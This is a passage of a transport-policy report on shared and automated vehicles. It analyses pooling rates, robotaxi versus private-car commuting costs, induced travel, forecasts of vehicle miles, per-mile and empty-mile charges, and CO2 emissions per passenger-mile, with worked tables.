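Pooling also made the average ride longer, at 15.9 minutes compared with 11.4 in the one-rider fleet. Allowing waits of ten minutes raised the average number of people sharing a car by 27 percent but cut the distance driven by only 3 percent, since the cars used some of the extra time to fetch people from further away. In the model, riders could not refuse to share, and easier travel did not lead anyone to travel more.

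### Pooling in Austin and Orlando

In their later model of Austin, Fagnant and Kockelman let some SAV riders share. Gurumurthy and colleagues report that pooling cut the added distance from 8 percent to 1 percent, but only when riders accepted rides more than 40 percent longer than direct ones. Total distance fell once the fleet served 11 percent of the region's trips. In another Austin model, by Levin and colleagues, total distance fell only when a small fleet of about 2,000 cars had to carry nearly 63,000 city-centre trips in two hours. With more cars, people had less need to share.

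Gurumurthy and Kockelman modelled a more spread-out region, Orlando, using travel data from mobile phone records. They found that a pooled fleet of 60,000 SAVs could serve around 60 percent of the region's single-occupant trips, with each vehicle carrying about 25 travellers per day. Even when the program made as many matches as it could, the fleet added about 3 percent to the distance driven, a small increase for a sprawling region. This result also assumes that travellers are willing to share rides.

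Total distance can still fall when people choose how to travel. A later Lisbon study by Martinez and Viegas, which Gurumurthy and colleagues also review, let travellers choose between walking, the underground, shared cars and automated minibuses. Total distance fell by 30 percent, with an average of 2.0 people in each car and 4.2 in each minibus. In that model, though, automated services had replaced taxis and buses, so travellers did not have the same choice as someone comparing Uber's solo and pooled prices on a phone.

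### What riders chose

Most people who had that choice rode alone. Schaller Consulting's *New York City Rate of Pooled Trips* shows that the percentage of ride-hailing trips that were pooled rose from the low teens in early 2017 to about 25 in early 2018, then levelled off despite heavy promotion by Uber and Lyft. New York is one of the densest American cities, so a shortage of riders to match is unlikely to explain the plateau.

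Lyft reported a more favorable figure in 2015, when it said half its San Francisco trips were carpools. Such figures depend on what a company counts as a carpool. FHWA classes a trip as ridesharing whenever the rider picks a service that may add another passenger, even if nobody else gets in, so a high rate of pooled requests can include many solo rides.

In *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?* (Schaller Consulting, 2021), the transport consultant Bruce Schaller used Uber and Lyft data from 2014 to 2020 to estimate how much driving these services added. He compared the vehicle miles of each ride-hailing trip, including the empty miles before the pick-up, with those the passenger would otherwise have caused. Vehicle miles for those trips rose by 97 percent in Chicago, 114 percent in New York, 118 percent in both San Francisco and California's suburbs, and 157 percent in Boston, even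 with pooling at its pre-pandemic level.

Many passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken public transport, so their rides replaced no car trips. People who left their own cars mostly chose solo rides, which Schaller attributes to travel time, reliability, comfort and privacy. In an earlier estimate reported by the Press Herald, solo services added 2.8 miles for every mile of personal driving they removed. Including pooled services lowered that figure only to 2.6.

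Lyft disputed Schaller's claims about shared rides. A spokeswoman said more than 250,000 Lyft passengers had given up their cars in the previous year (The Drive, *Services Like UberPool and Lyft Line Are Making Traffic Worse, Report Says*). If so, their other driving might have fallen too, which a trip-by-trip comparison would miss. Schaller's 2021 work found no overall shift away from car ownership in areas with heavy ride-hailing use, though that does not rule out a smaller effect.

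Schaller also worked out what it would take for ride-hailing to add no driving. Streetsblog USA's *Study Taking an App Taxi More Than Doubles Your Roadway Impact* (2021) lists five conditions, all of which would have to be met. One is that empty miles fall to 20 percent of the total, when they had never been below 35 percent in the cities he studied. Another is that the unshared part of pooled rides, such as the stretch before the second passenger gets in, falls from 48 percent of pooled passenger-miles to 20 percent. The services would also need much more pooling, and most of their passengers would have to be people switching from private cars.

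Automation does not remove most of these obstacles. Waymo's cars in California already drive more than 40 percent of their miles empty, and passengers who dislike sharing with strangers may like it even less with no driver present. Carpooling surveys cited by Santi and colleagues also found that extra time and loss of privacy were the two main deterrents. Removing the driver's wage could make both pooled and solo rides cheaper without necessarily widening the price gap between them.

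### Automated shuttles in service and in simulation

Robotaxis carry one party at a time, so the automated vehicles that strangers share are mainly shuttles on public transport or local routes. Their operators often keep an attendant aboard to help passengers and take over if necessary, according to *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (Lu, Santanam and colleagues, 2026). Microtransit is public transport that runs on request, usually in small vehicles.

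Lu and colleagues simulated an automated version of MARTA Reach, a six-month pilot in 2022 in which Atlanta's transit agency ran human-driven shuttles that connected with its buses and trains. They used the requests from the pilot's busiest day in two zones and a fleet of six-seat minivans. The automated vans differed from the human-driven ones in two ways. They responded to requests at once, whereas idle drivers in the pilot took 43 seconds on average. The vans could also change route between stops, which the agency's safety rules forbade drivers to do.

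With the pilot's fleet sizes, automation cut empty driving by 26 percent in the West Atlanta zone and 6 percent in the Belvedere zone. Average waits, which were roughly six to ten minutes with human drivers, fell slightly, and time on board barely changed.

Riders still shared little. Lu and colleagues call the sharing rate, the portion of the distance driven with more than one passenger, "relatively low", and it includes people who booked together. In West Atlanta, six vans working 13 hours served 82 trips, about one per van per hour, so a second request rarely came at the right moment. As demand rose, smaller fleets had higher sharing rates, but people also waited longer. At triple the demand, one trip in twenty in West Atlanta had a wait of more than 37 minutes, counting all fleet sizes together. Automation made these vans better at reaching people but did not reliably fill them, and in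 West Atlanta the automated vans had a lower sharing rate than the human-driven ones when demand was low.

### Ways to make sharing more attractive

The obvious remedy is a larger discount. *Incentive-driven transition to high ride-sharing adoption*, which draws on more than 250 million New York ride requests from 2019, treats incentives as a way to move riders from low to high rates of sharing. But the operator saves the miles that fund a discount only when it finds a match. If its costs depend on distance alone, pooling Rosa and Ted allows fares 37 percent lower than for separate cars. If it finds Rosa a partner like Ted only half the time, it can afford a discount of 19 percent. A bigger discount might attract enough riders to raise the match rate and pay for itself, but somebody has to cover the losses until then.

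Private compartments would restore riders' privacy but would not remove the detour. Santi and colleagues thought that taxis combining three or more trips might need compartments or larger vehicles, and doubted that the gain would cover the expense. With delays limited to five minutes, allowing a third trip raised the share of taxi trips saved from about 50 to about 60 percent.

Fixed corridors bring riders together before they board. In the Lisbon model, having many riders start near each other did more to fill cars than having them finish near each other. The International Transport Forum also describes a New Jersey study in which riders walked to a station and waited for others going the same way. Cars were fuller when riders waited longer and had destinations close together. Corridors avoid much of the detour, but riders must walk at both ends, as with a bus.

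Purpose-built shuttles are useful where many people travel together, but in Lisbon the largest cars covered only about 6 percent of the pooled fleet's distance. New designs could also make riding alone cheaper. A Columbia University study reviewed by the International Transport Forum estimated that in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a shared automated car of conventional design would cost 41 cents a mile and a purpose-built car for one or two people would cost 15 cents. At that price, passengers would save little money by sharing.

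## Commuting time and extra travel

Most American commuters do not ride with strangers. In 2024, 69.2 percent of workers drove to work alone, 9.2 percent carpooled, 3.7 percent took public transport and 13.3 percent worked at home, according to census figures in *How Long Is the Journey to Work?* (2026). Solo drivers took 26.5 minutes each way on average, and public transport riders took 49.5 minutes.

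Automation would make a solo driver's commute less of a burden, but would not by itself shorten it. The commuter could read, answer messages or doze instead of driving. Thrun's 2010 promise to free up people's time is based on this. Automated vehicles might also speed up traffic by using road space better, but that depends on how many cars are automated.

Kilcoyne objected that people take pleasant trips more often. Transport researchers call this induced travel, meaning travel that happens only because it has become cheaper, easier or quicker. The extra travel benefits the people who choose it. A family that moves to a bigger house because the longer commute has become bearable would not have moved unless it gained something. But other people bear much of the harm from the added traffic and pollution, and the family has no reason to take that into account.

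### What a commute costs

Economists measure the burden of a trip by its generalised cost, which adds the value of the time to the money spent:

**Generalised cost = money + (time × value of travel time)**

The value of travel time is the amount a person would pay to shorten a trip by an hour, and it depends on the conditions. Most people would pay more to avoid an hour standing on a packed train than an hour in a comfortable seat. An automated vehicle can therefore lower the generalised cost of a commute, which includes both money and the value of time, by making the trip more comfortable, even if it takes as long as before.

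Suppose a commuter drives 15 miles to work in 30 minutes. Fuel and wear cost 20 cents a mile, and the commuter values an hour of driving at $20, roughly half the average American wage. The drive costs $3 in fuel and wear and takes time the commuter values at $10.

A private AV uses about as much fuel as a conventional car, but makes travel time less unpleasant. *Driving the Future* (Shatnawi, Gonzalez and Mikayilov, 2025) cites earlier estimates that automation would cut the cost of travel time by 25 to 45 percent, with a theoretical maximum of 60 percent. A 40 percent cut lowers the commuter's value of time to $12 an hour. This calculation excludes the price of the car because it affects whether someone buys an AV, but not whether an owner takes one more trip.

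Robotaxi fares vary, and an Axios reporter has seen them reach $30 for a 15-minute trip (*What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, 2026). The table uses $3.25 a mile, which Quartz reports is S&P Global's median for rides with a human driver. S&P expects robotaxis to become more than 60 percent cheaper than that, so the last row uses $1.30 a mile. Both robotaxi rows include a five-minute wait, valued at $20 an hour.

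| 15-mile commute, one way | Money | Time | Generalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving one's own car | $3.00 | $10.00 | $13.00 |
| Private AV | $3.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| Robotaxi at $3.25 a mile | $48.75 | $7.67 | $56.42 |
| Robotaxi at $1.30 a mile | $19.50 | $7.67 | $27.17 |

The same commute feels 31 percent cheaper in a private AV. At the same speed, the old $13 would take the commuter nearly 22 miles in 43 minutes. The commuter may not move, but a house 22 miles from work is now as acceptable as one 15 miles away was before.

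A robotaxi removes the same burden but more than quadruples the total cost. To match the total cost of the commuter's own car, the fare would have to fall to about 36 cents a mile. So at today's fares, few car owners will commute this far by robotaxi, let alone move further out because of it.

If parking costs $20 a day, driving costs $23 each way instead of $13, which is still less than the cheaper robotaxi. A commuter who could do without a car altogether would also save on insurance and depreciation. At 70 cents a mile for all the costs of owning and running a car, the drive costs $20.50 each way. Parking raises that to $30.50, which is more than the same trip in the $1.30-a-mile robotaxi.

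Operators also have a reason not to build their business around commuters. AV fleets have high fixed costs, which companies will try to recover by keeping every car busy, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026). That leaves few spare cars for rush hour, so operators will find it hard to meet all peak demand.

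On short trips, however, a robotaxi can have a slightly lower generalised cost than a bus. Suppose someone without a car wants to go three miles across town. The bus costs $2.50 and takes 35 minutes including the wait, for a generalised cost of about $14. A robotaxi at $3.25 a mile has a generalised cost of about $13, counting nine minutes of riding and five of waiting. Robotaxis at current fares therefore seem more likely to replace a slow bus ride, or prompt a short extra trip, than to lengthen a commute.

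### Would people use the time?

The 40 percent cut is the example's most important assumption, and much of the support for it comes from surveys. Kolarova and colleagues asked people in Germany to choose between hypothetical trips and estimated that riding in an AV would lower the value of commuting time by about 41 percent compared with driving. They found no significant change for shopping and leisure trips. Respondents also preferred private AVs to shared ones, so the table may overstate the robotaxi's appeal by applying the same cut to both.

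Malokin and colleagues found that being able to use travel time productively could lead people to accept much longer commutes by car. But when Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan surveyed Americans in 2014, about 36 percent expected to be too apprehensive in a self-driving car to do anything but watch the road, and another 23 percent said they would not ride in one. Some people also get sick when they read in a car.

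Passengers' nervousness can fade quickly. One Axios reader was prepared for a panic attack on a highway trip by Waymo but felt calm and in control. The people who answered in 2014 had never seen a driverless taxi, so their answers probably overstate how nervous commuters would be today. Motion sickness is less likely to go away with practice, and a 20-minute trip will never leave much time for work.

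The value of travel time may fall even if commuters do nothing productive on the way, as long as they arrive less tired.

### What people do when someone else drives

Harb and colleagues used chauffeurs to simulate private AVs, because nobody can yet observe American households with them. In their first experiment, published in 2018, 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area received 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use within a week. Like an AV, the chauffeur could take them anywhere or run an errand without them. The researchers tracked participants' travel during that week and the weeks before and after. Vehicle miles rose by 83 percent while the chauffeurs were available.

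In a later experiment, 43 households in the Sacramento region had chauffeurs for one or two weeks. Their vehicle miles rose by about 60 percent, and older participants more than doubled theirs. Over half of the extra miles, or at least 19 percent of the new total, were driven with no household member in the car. Trips by public transport fell by about 70 percent.

The increases are too large to ignore, but they probably overstate the extra travel an AV would cause in an ordinary week. The chauffeur service was free and temporary, so households had reason to bring errands and visits forward, and those that volunteered may have had the most to gain. A chauffeur can also collect a parcel from a shop, whereas an empty car needs someone there to load it. Other biases would make the trial understate the increase. A few people may hesitate to send a driver out at midnight or make one wait for hours,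 and two weeks is too short for people to change jobs or move house.

Evidence from longer use comes from Hardman, who questioned 35 users of Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation (Level 2) system. Nineteen travelled more often and took longer trips, and about a third had driven some long journeys that they would otherwise have flown. They mostly attributed this to lower stress and fatigue. None of them could work or sleep on the way, so making driving easier was enough to change how far they drove.

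Hardman's 35 interviewees are too few to give a rate for the population, and people who expect to drive a lot are more likely to pay for Autopilot. Lehtonen and colleagues studied a larger group of 359 European drivers who had experienced automated driving on real roads. A quarter expected to take more trips with it, 39 percent expected to take longer ones, and 81 percent would use it on trips they already made. These figures reflect expectations, whereas Hardman's interviewees described what they had done.

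Shatnawi and colleagues estimated how driving responds to cost from the 2022 US National Household Travel Survey. They found an elasticity of −0.565 for the cost of travel time, meaning that a 1 percent fall in that cost goes with about 0.565 percent more driving. If the elasticity holds for large changes, the 25 percent cut they took from earlier research would produce 18 percent more driving, and the 45 percent cut would produce 40 percent more. The elasticity ranged from −0.51 to −1.84 across income groups. Richer households responded most, and they would probably also buy private AVs first.

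Automated vehicles may increase travel less than faster roads do. When a new road makes a trip quicker, people can drive further without spending more of the day in the car. An automated vehicle makes time in the car easier but doesn't make the trip quicker. Someone who drives 40 percent more miles at the same speed spends 40 percent more time in the car, and must give up something else to do it.

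### Moving further from work

Households rarely move home within a week or two, so researchers use models to estimate this longest-lasting effect. Gelauff and colleagues projected that total driving would rise by 5 to 25 percent as easier commutes led people to move to the suburbs. In their model of the Netherlands, comfortable private cars spread the population out, but door-to-door automated public transport draws people towards cities. The combination favours the largest and most attractive cities.

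Surveys in China are consistent with that second effect. Guo and Huo asked residents of the country's biggest cities where they would live if SAVs were available, and most became more inclined to move downtown, because an SAV would make the centre easier, cheaper and faster to get around. Private AVs are best suited to long drives with free parking at both ends, while SAVs are best suited to places where the next car is close and parking is expensive, which is a reason to expect SAVs to cause less sprawl.

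Claims about sprawl can also be exaggerated. AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) gives the example of a worker who used to limit the commute to 30 minutes and now tolerates 60. In the worked example, a 60-minute, 30-mile commute would cost $6 for the travel itself, leaving $7 for the worker's time if the total is to stay at $13. The value of travel time would have to fall by 65 percent, more than the 60 percent maximum that Shatnawi and colleagues cite. Some workers would accept an hour's commute in return for a cheaper house, but the comfort of the car alone would not be enough to persuade the worker in this example.

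Working from home makes automation's effect on commuting harder to forecast. The share of American workers who work from home rose from 5.7 percent in 2019 to 13.3 percent in 2024, which reduces the number of commutes that automation could lengthen. But people who go to the office two days a week can tolerate a longer trip than people who go five, so an easier drive might lead them to live farther from work.

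### An average of 26 studies

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined 26 earlier studies in *Navigating the Future of Transportation* (2026) and found that widespread adoption of automated vehicles raised vehicle miles by 5.95 percent on average. In *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026), Naz said the increase was about 5.3 percent for shared automated vehicles and 6.9 percent for private ones.

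Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 5.95 percent would mean nearly 200 billion more. The effect on commuters depends on when and where those miles fall. A formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads introduced in the 1960s, and that planners still use, gives the time to travel a stretch of road:

**Time = free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (traffic / capacity)⁴)**

On a road exactly at capacity, 5.95 percent more traffic increases the delay by 26 percent, which adds one minute to a 30-minute commute that already includes just under four minutes of delay. The formula behind these figures ignores queues that back up from one junction into the next, and delays grow much faster where that happens. Vox's *The biggest drawback of driverless cars* (2026) explains that a few extra cars can turn a mild slowdown into stop-and-go traffic. Streetsblog USA reports that Mattingly told Vox the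 increase would be "completely sufficient to break the road". That seems right for a city's worst junctions, but drivers on a suburban road at midday would not notice the increase.

Forecasts vary far more than the average suggests. In Martinez and Viegas's forecast for Lisbon, pooled cars and minibuses reduced driving by 30 percent. Huang and colleagues found a cut of about 3.6 percent when SAVs took people to and from public transport. A simulation of Halifax, Canada, produced increases of 1.7 to 14 percent with SAVs serving only 15 to 20 percent of trips. Sun and colleagues projected that driving in California would grow by 30 to 60 percent by 2050 with private AVs and no new policy. An earlier review from the Technical University of Vienna, which Mobility Lab summarises, estimated an increase of 15 to 59 percent if many people have private AVs. Naz and Mattingly's figure of 6.9 percent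 for private AVs is less than half the low end of that range.

The studies' results differ because their assumptions differ about what share of trips automated vehicles replace (from a tenth to nearly all), whether passengers share rides, and whether people can travel more. If half of a set of studies assumed pooling and found a 20 percent cut in driving, and the other half assumed solo travel and found a 32 percent rise, the average would be a 6 percent rise that none of them had predicted. The average is good evidence that researchers tend to expect more driving, but it is not a forecast for any particular city. For the same reason, the 1.6-point gap between shared and private AVs is too small to base a policy on.

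Naz and Mattingly also warned that empty driving could as much as double the miles a city's population drives each day. That would require an empty mile for every mile with a passenger, as when each commuter's car drives home to park and returns in the evening. Traffic on routes into a city centre could come close to doubling this way, but a whole region's traffic is very unlikely to.

### Modelling and measuring

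In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, William Riggs (2026) of the University of San Francisco objects to relying on models to estimate extra travel. He classified the studies in the meta-analysis, counting 25 where Naz and Mattingly report 26. Most are simulations that use invented demand or travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. They assume a lower value of travel time, which leads the models to predict more driving. Few use observed data on riders, occupancy or fares. Riggs contrasts this with Waymo's record, in which the share of miles driven empty fell from about 63 percent to about 44 percent after 2023. He wants future studies to meet a minimum standard for operating data.

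The criticism of the inputs is fair, because a model that assumes cheap, pleasant travel cannot show that people will find it so. The worked example above has the same weakness. At $3.25 a mile, the mechanism behind many of the forecasts has little effect on robotaxi commuters.

But Waymo's record suggests that the models underestimate empty driving rather than exaggerate it. Nearly all the reduction in empty miles per trip came in the service's first four months, and the empty share of miles was back up to 47.9 percent in the summer of 2026. Even 44 percent is far above the modellers' estimates. Gurumurthy and colleagues put the empty share at about 14 percent for a city-wide SAV fleet, de Souza and colleagues at 17 percent for Bloomington, Illinois, and Huang and colleagues at roughly 25 percent. Replacing those figures with 44 percent would make the modelled fleets drive between 34 and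 54 percent further for the same passengers.

Operating data also cannot show whether robotaxis increase total driving. Waymo's filings include the miles its cars drove but not the miles its riders would have driven, walked or skipped without Waymo. Robotaxi data also provide little evidence about private AVs, which account for the largest projected increases. The chauffeur experiments come closest to measuring the effect of private AVs, and they found far more extra driving than the average model projects.

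### What robotaxi trips replace

The traffic a robotaxi ride adds depends mostly on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. With 44 percent of its miles empty, a robotaxi drives 1.79 miles for every mile of the passenger's ride. An Uber with 40 percent empty miles drives 1.67, so replacing it with a robotaxi adds only about 7 percent to the miles driven. The increase is 79 percent if the passenger would have driven, and all 1.79 miles are new if the passenger would have walked.

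There is better data on how passengers would otherwise have travelled for human-driven ride-hailing than for robotaxis. *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (Streetsblog California, 2024) reports a UC Davis analysis of data from ride-hailing users around San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. For 47 percent of the rides, the passenger would otherwise have walked, cycled, carpooled or taken public transport. Almost 6 percent were trips that people would not otherwise have made. If robotaxi riders behaved the same way, 100 one-mile rides would add 179 vehicle miles and remove little more than 47, because at most about 47 of the passengers would otherwise have gone by car without carpooling.

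Robotaxi riders may differ, since many already used Uber. YipitData, which analyses shoppers' electronic receipts, followed 268 established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. In the six months before that, they averaged 18.6 Uber trips each, 72 percent more than customers who never tried Waymo. Since they were already paying for rides, a good share of their Waymo trips probably replaced trips in other hired cars.

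Uber's own documents indicate that Waymo's arrival increased Uber trips instead of displacing them, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports. Uber was addressing investors and had good reason to present a rival as harmless, but independent evidence from Asia suggests a similar effect.

Shen, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Automation*, studied the first ride-hailing platform in its region to introduce robotaxis. Customers could request a robotaxi and an ordinary car at once, and the platform sent whichever was available. Chance largely decided which car these customers got, so the researchers could compare how those who got a robotaxi and those who got an ordinary car changed afterwards. Riders who got a robotaxi took 23.2 percent more rides a week on the platform. Their rides from requests that did not include a robotaxi rose by 10.2 percent.

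Part of the rise came from customers switching between companies. Customers who also used rival platforms took more rides with this one where its robotaxis ran, and fewer where they didn't. Customers who used only this platform also took more ordinary rides in the robotaxi areas, spread over more times and places, which Shen and colleagues interpret as new demand for ride-hailing. These extra rides may not be new travel, though, because some may have replaced bus trips, walks or drives, which the platform doesn't record.

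Most of these rides are probably not long commutes. The average Waymo ride in California was 3.8 miles in December 2025, about a quarter of the distance in the worked example. In Waymo's own survey of San Francisco riders, described in The Robot Report, about 30 percent of rides went to local businesses. Over half of the riders had used Waymo for medical appointments in the previous couple of months, and 36 percent had used it to connect with public transport. The last figure is the share of riders who had ever done this, so it is a poor guide to the share of rides that connect with trains and buses.

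Commuting must account for some of the rest. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* compared rides from September 2023 to August 2024 with the characteristics of each area, and found more demand where jobs were dense, streets were walkable and land uses were mixed. Diners and shoppers travel to such places as well as workers, and Waymo's monthly totals do not include trip purpose. Walking or taking a bus is also easiest there, so robotaxis have grown where they can replace walking and bus trips, which add the least traffic.

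Early riders are also not representative of the public. Abdelhalim cites *Riding into the Future* (2026), a San Francisco study by Greifenstein, Nordhoff and colleagues, as evidence that individual interest in robotaxis is ahead of broader social acceptance. If wider acceptance brings in people who now drive or take the bus, the mix of trips that robotaxis replace will change.

### Charging for miles

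Economists usually propose reducing extra driving by charging drivers for the costs they impose on others. A per-mile charge, or VMT tax, applies to all distance driven. An empty-mile charge applies only when nobody is aboard, and a congestion charge applies at busy times or in busy places. Naz and Mattingly favour congestion pricing and higher fees for empty miles, and expect incentives to work from home to help too.

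Sun and colleagues modelled a per-mile charge in California. They projected that travel would grow by 30 to 60 percent with private AVs and no new policies, but by much less with shared AVs and the charge. Other modelling of the state found that a moderate fee could cancel the projected increase entirely. Todd Litman, a Canadian transport analyst, has suggested that charging a few cents a mile in the right places would keep traffic moving.

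A charge of a few cents a mile would offset only a small part of the commuter's gain. The private AV lowered the cost of a 15-mile trip by $4, and offsetting all of that would take a charge of about 27 cents a mile. Shatnawi and colleagues' elasticities lead to nearly the same number. They estimate that driving responds less to fuel cost (an elasticity of −0.337) than to time cost. If running costs work like fuel costs, the running cost of 20 cents a mile would have to rise by about 135 percent to offset a 40 percent cut in time cost. A smaller charge can still hold down total driving because people without an AV would also pay it and drive less, although AV owners would still drive more than before.

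The charge should match the harm that a mile does to other people, rather than take back the whole gain. That harm is large on a full road at 8 a.m. and small on an empty one at noon. A flat per-mile charge ignores this difference, while congestion pricing charges more when roads are full, which gives people a reason to travel earlier or later. Mattingly told Lopez that congestion in an area like Dallas–Fort Worth will probably get worse unless some travel moves to other times of day.

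Empty private cars are a clearer target, since no passenger loses a trip if they stay parked. *Modeling and Planning for Future Multimodal Transportation with Household Owned Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation at UC Irvine, examines cars that park remotely, return home or go to serve another member of the household. If the commuter's AV drives home to avoid a $20 parking fee and returns in the evening, it covers 30 empty miles at a cost of $6. A charge of about 47 cents per empty mile would make this as expensive as parking downtown. If the car could park free three miles away, it would drive only six empty miles, and the charge would have to exceed $3 a mile to stop it. A moderate charge would therefore end the long empty drives and permit the short ones, which is roughly what a city should want.

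Robotaxi operators pay the running costs of their empty miles but nothing for the road space their cars occupy while driving them. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* calculates that Waymo would have paid between $17 million and $27 million in parking fees if its cars in California had parked for the hours they spent cruising empty, at the usual rates in downtown San Francisco and Los Angeles. A city that charges for parking but not for cruising gives operators a reason to keep their cars moving, while one that charges only for cruising will have its kerbs filled with parked robotaxis.

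Smith and Wansley consider congestion pricing and a tax on vehicle miles traveled for robotaxis. A few companies can comply with complicated rules more easily than millions of drivers can, and are less likely to vote an official out of office. About 92 percent of American households have a motor vehicle, which helps explain why charges on ordinary driving are unpopular.

Fleets are easy to charge by the mile, but charging only fleets would miss private AVs, which give their owners a reason to drive further. A charge of 27 cents a mile would add about $4 to the robotaxi commute, which already costs over $56, and nothing to the private AV commute, which costs $9. Smith and Wansley warn against charges that distort people's choice between ways of travelling. A charge on all cars would avoid this, but it is the charge voters are most likely to resist. Smith and Wansley want governments to act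 now, because new rules will become harder to impose as robotaxis and automated cars become more widespread and popular.

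## Emissions per passenger-mile

Greenblatt and Saxena (2015), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, argued in *Autonomous taxis could greatly reduce greenhouse-gas emissions of US light-duty vehicles* that more driving does not have to mean more carbon dioxide if each mile is clean enough. They estimated that an electric robotaxi in 2030 would emit 87 to 94 percent less greenhouse gas per mile than the average petrol car of 2014. Uber (2017) attached the paper to an email to the European Commission and cited a cut of more than 90 percent per vehicle mile.

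Little of that cut comes from cars driving themselves. Greenblatt and Saxena excluded any savings that automated driving might bring. Their result comes from electric motors, cleaner power stations and small cars matched to the number of riders. They also counted emissions per vehicle mile, so a mile driven empty counts the same as a mile with a full car.

Supporters of SAVs also expect smoother driving, building fewer cars and pooling to reduce emissions. Empty miles, the electricity used by onboard computers, and extra travel increase them. Some of these effects depend on automation and some on sharing. Electric drive, which saves the most, requires neither, because households can already buy and drive electric cars.

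### A formula and an example

The emissions from carrying one person one mile are:

**CO2 per passenger-mile = (energy per mile × carbon intensity) / (occupancy × (1 − empty share))**

Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted in producing a unit of energy, measured for electricity in grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The denominator is the same as in the formula for vehicle miles. Multiplying emissions per passenger-mile by total passenger-miles gives total emissions, so extra travel adds to the total.

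A petrol car emits about 400 grams of carbon dioxide per vehicle-mile, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency average quoted in Electrify News' *Rivian Emissions Report*. This figure covers only exhaust emissions. The example assumes that a private electric car uses 0.30 kWh per mile and that its electricity has a carbon intensity of 370 grams per kWh, close to the recent US average, so it emits 111 grams per mile. It assumes that the robotaxi uses 0.35 kWh per mile, with the extra 0.05 kWh powering its computers and sensors. The robotaxi's occupancy and share of miles driven empty are those of Waymo's service in California.

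A bus's emissions per passenger-mile depend heavily on how full it is. The average American bus carried 9.2 people before the pandemic, according to Hawkins and Kockelman (2023) in *Supporting Decarbonization Through Vehicle Rightsizing, Automation, and Ride-Splitting*. They also cite a Canadian estimate that an electric car needs to carry 2 to 2.4 people to match the emissions per passenger-mile of an electric bus carrying 15, so the bus emits roughly six to seven and a half times as much per mile as the car. The diesel bus in the table gets four miles to the gallon.

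| | Grams of CO2 per vehicle mile | Occupancy | Empty share | Grams of CO2 per passenger-mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol car, driver alone | 400 | 1 | 0% | 400 |
| Petrol car, 1.5 people | 400 | 1.5 | 0% | 267 |
| Petrol Uber | 400 | 1.4 | 40% | 476 |
| Electric car, driver alone | 111 | 1 | 0% | 111 |
| Electric car, 1.5 people | 111 | 1.5 | 0% | 74 |
| Electric Uber | 111 | 1.4 | 40% | 132 |
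| Electric robotaxi | 130 | 1.4 | 44% | 165 |
| Diesel bus, average load | 2,550 | 9.2 | left out | 277 |
| Electric bus, average load | 690–830 | 9.2 | left out | 75–90 |

The robotaxi emits 38 percent less per passenger-mile than a petrol car carrying 1.5 people and 65 percent less than a petrol Uber, but more than twice as much as a private electric car carrying 1.5 people. A company that wants to look green therefore has an incentive to use the petrol Uber as its comparison, while a critic has an incentive to use the private electric car.

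Better dispatching would not close the gap with the private electric car. If the robotaxi drove no empty miles, it would still emit 93 grams per passenger-mile. With 44 percent of its miles empty, it would need an average of 3.1 people aboard to match the private car.

The 0.35 kWh may also be too low for the robotaxi. The US government rates the Jaguar I-Pace, the car on which Waymo built its California service, at about 0.44 kWh a mile, not counting the self-driving equipment. Using that figure would raise the result to 208 grams. On a grid that emits more than about 600 grams per kWh, which means one that burns a lot of coal, the robotaxi in the table would emit more than the petrol car with 1.5 people.

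The bus figures are averages, and emissions per passenger-mile vary widely with ridership. Hawkins and Kockelman report average loads from 3.9 people in Wyoming to 15.6 in New Jersey, so a diesel bus emits about 650 grams per passenger-mile in Wyoming and about 160 in New Jersey, roughly the same as the robotaxi. But a half-empty bus runs whether or not one more person gets on, so when a passenger switches to a robotaxi, the bus's emissions stay nearly the same and the robotaxi adds to them.

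The effect on emissions therefore depends on how the riders would have travelled otherwise. In the earlier example based on the California ride-hailing survey, 100 one-mile robotaxi rides replace about 47 car trips. The robotaxis drive 179 miles and emit about 23 kilograms of CO2, while the 47 trips would have emitted about 19 in petrol cars, so emissions rise even though the robotaxis are electric. If all 100 rides had replaced petrol Uber rides, emissions would fall from 67 kilograms to 23. Many early Waymo customers were regular Uber users, so some Waymo rides probably do cut emissions in this way.

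### Electric drive and the grid

Automation and sharing may still lower emissions if they bring electric cars into use sooner. Greenblatt and Saxena compared the yearly cost of owning different kinds of car. At 12,000 miles a year, about what a private car covers, a petrol car was cheapest in 2014 and a hybrid would be cheapest in 2030. Electric cars cost more to buy but less to run, so they were cheapest at 70,000 miles a year in 2014 and would be cheapest from 40,000 in 2030. Taxis drive that far, so a fleet owner would go electric to save money, whereas a household would need some other reason.

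That argument was stronger in 2015, when few households had an electric car. Fleets also lose income while their taxis charge, a problem households mostly avoid. Tang, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,440 combinations of demand, vehicle type and service. On average, electric fleets turned down 8 to 12 percent more trips than petrol fleets, and they concluded that making 40 to 60 percent of the fleet electric was a good trade-off between emissions, service and cost.

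At today's share of empty miles, the robotaxi in the example would emit about 338 grams per passenger-mile if it drove half its miles on petrol, which is more than the private petrol car with 1.5 people. Waymo runs an all-electric fleet in California, so the trade-off does not require operators to buy petrol cars. They can add chargers or spare vehicles instead, at a cost.

Li and Jenn (2024), in *Mobility, Energy, and Emissions Impacts of SAEVs to Disadvantaged Communities in California*, provide the clearest test of how much sharing and automation add. They took forecasts of the state's travel in 2050 from Sun and colleagues, who also projected growth in driving under private AVs. Li and Jenn then fed the charging demand into a model of the power plants of the western United States, which runs the cheapest plants first, and added up the emissions. One SAV scenario has few empty miles, while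 the other has more empty miles and 15 percent more trips. Both assume that many people who now drive alone would share.

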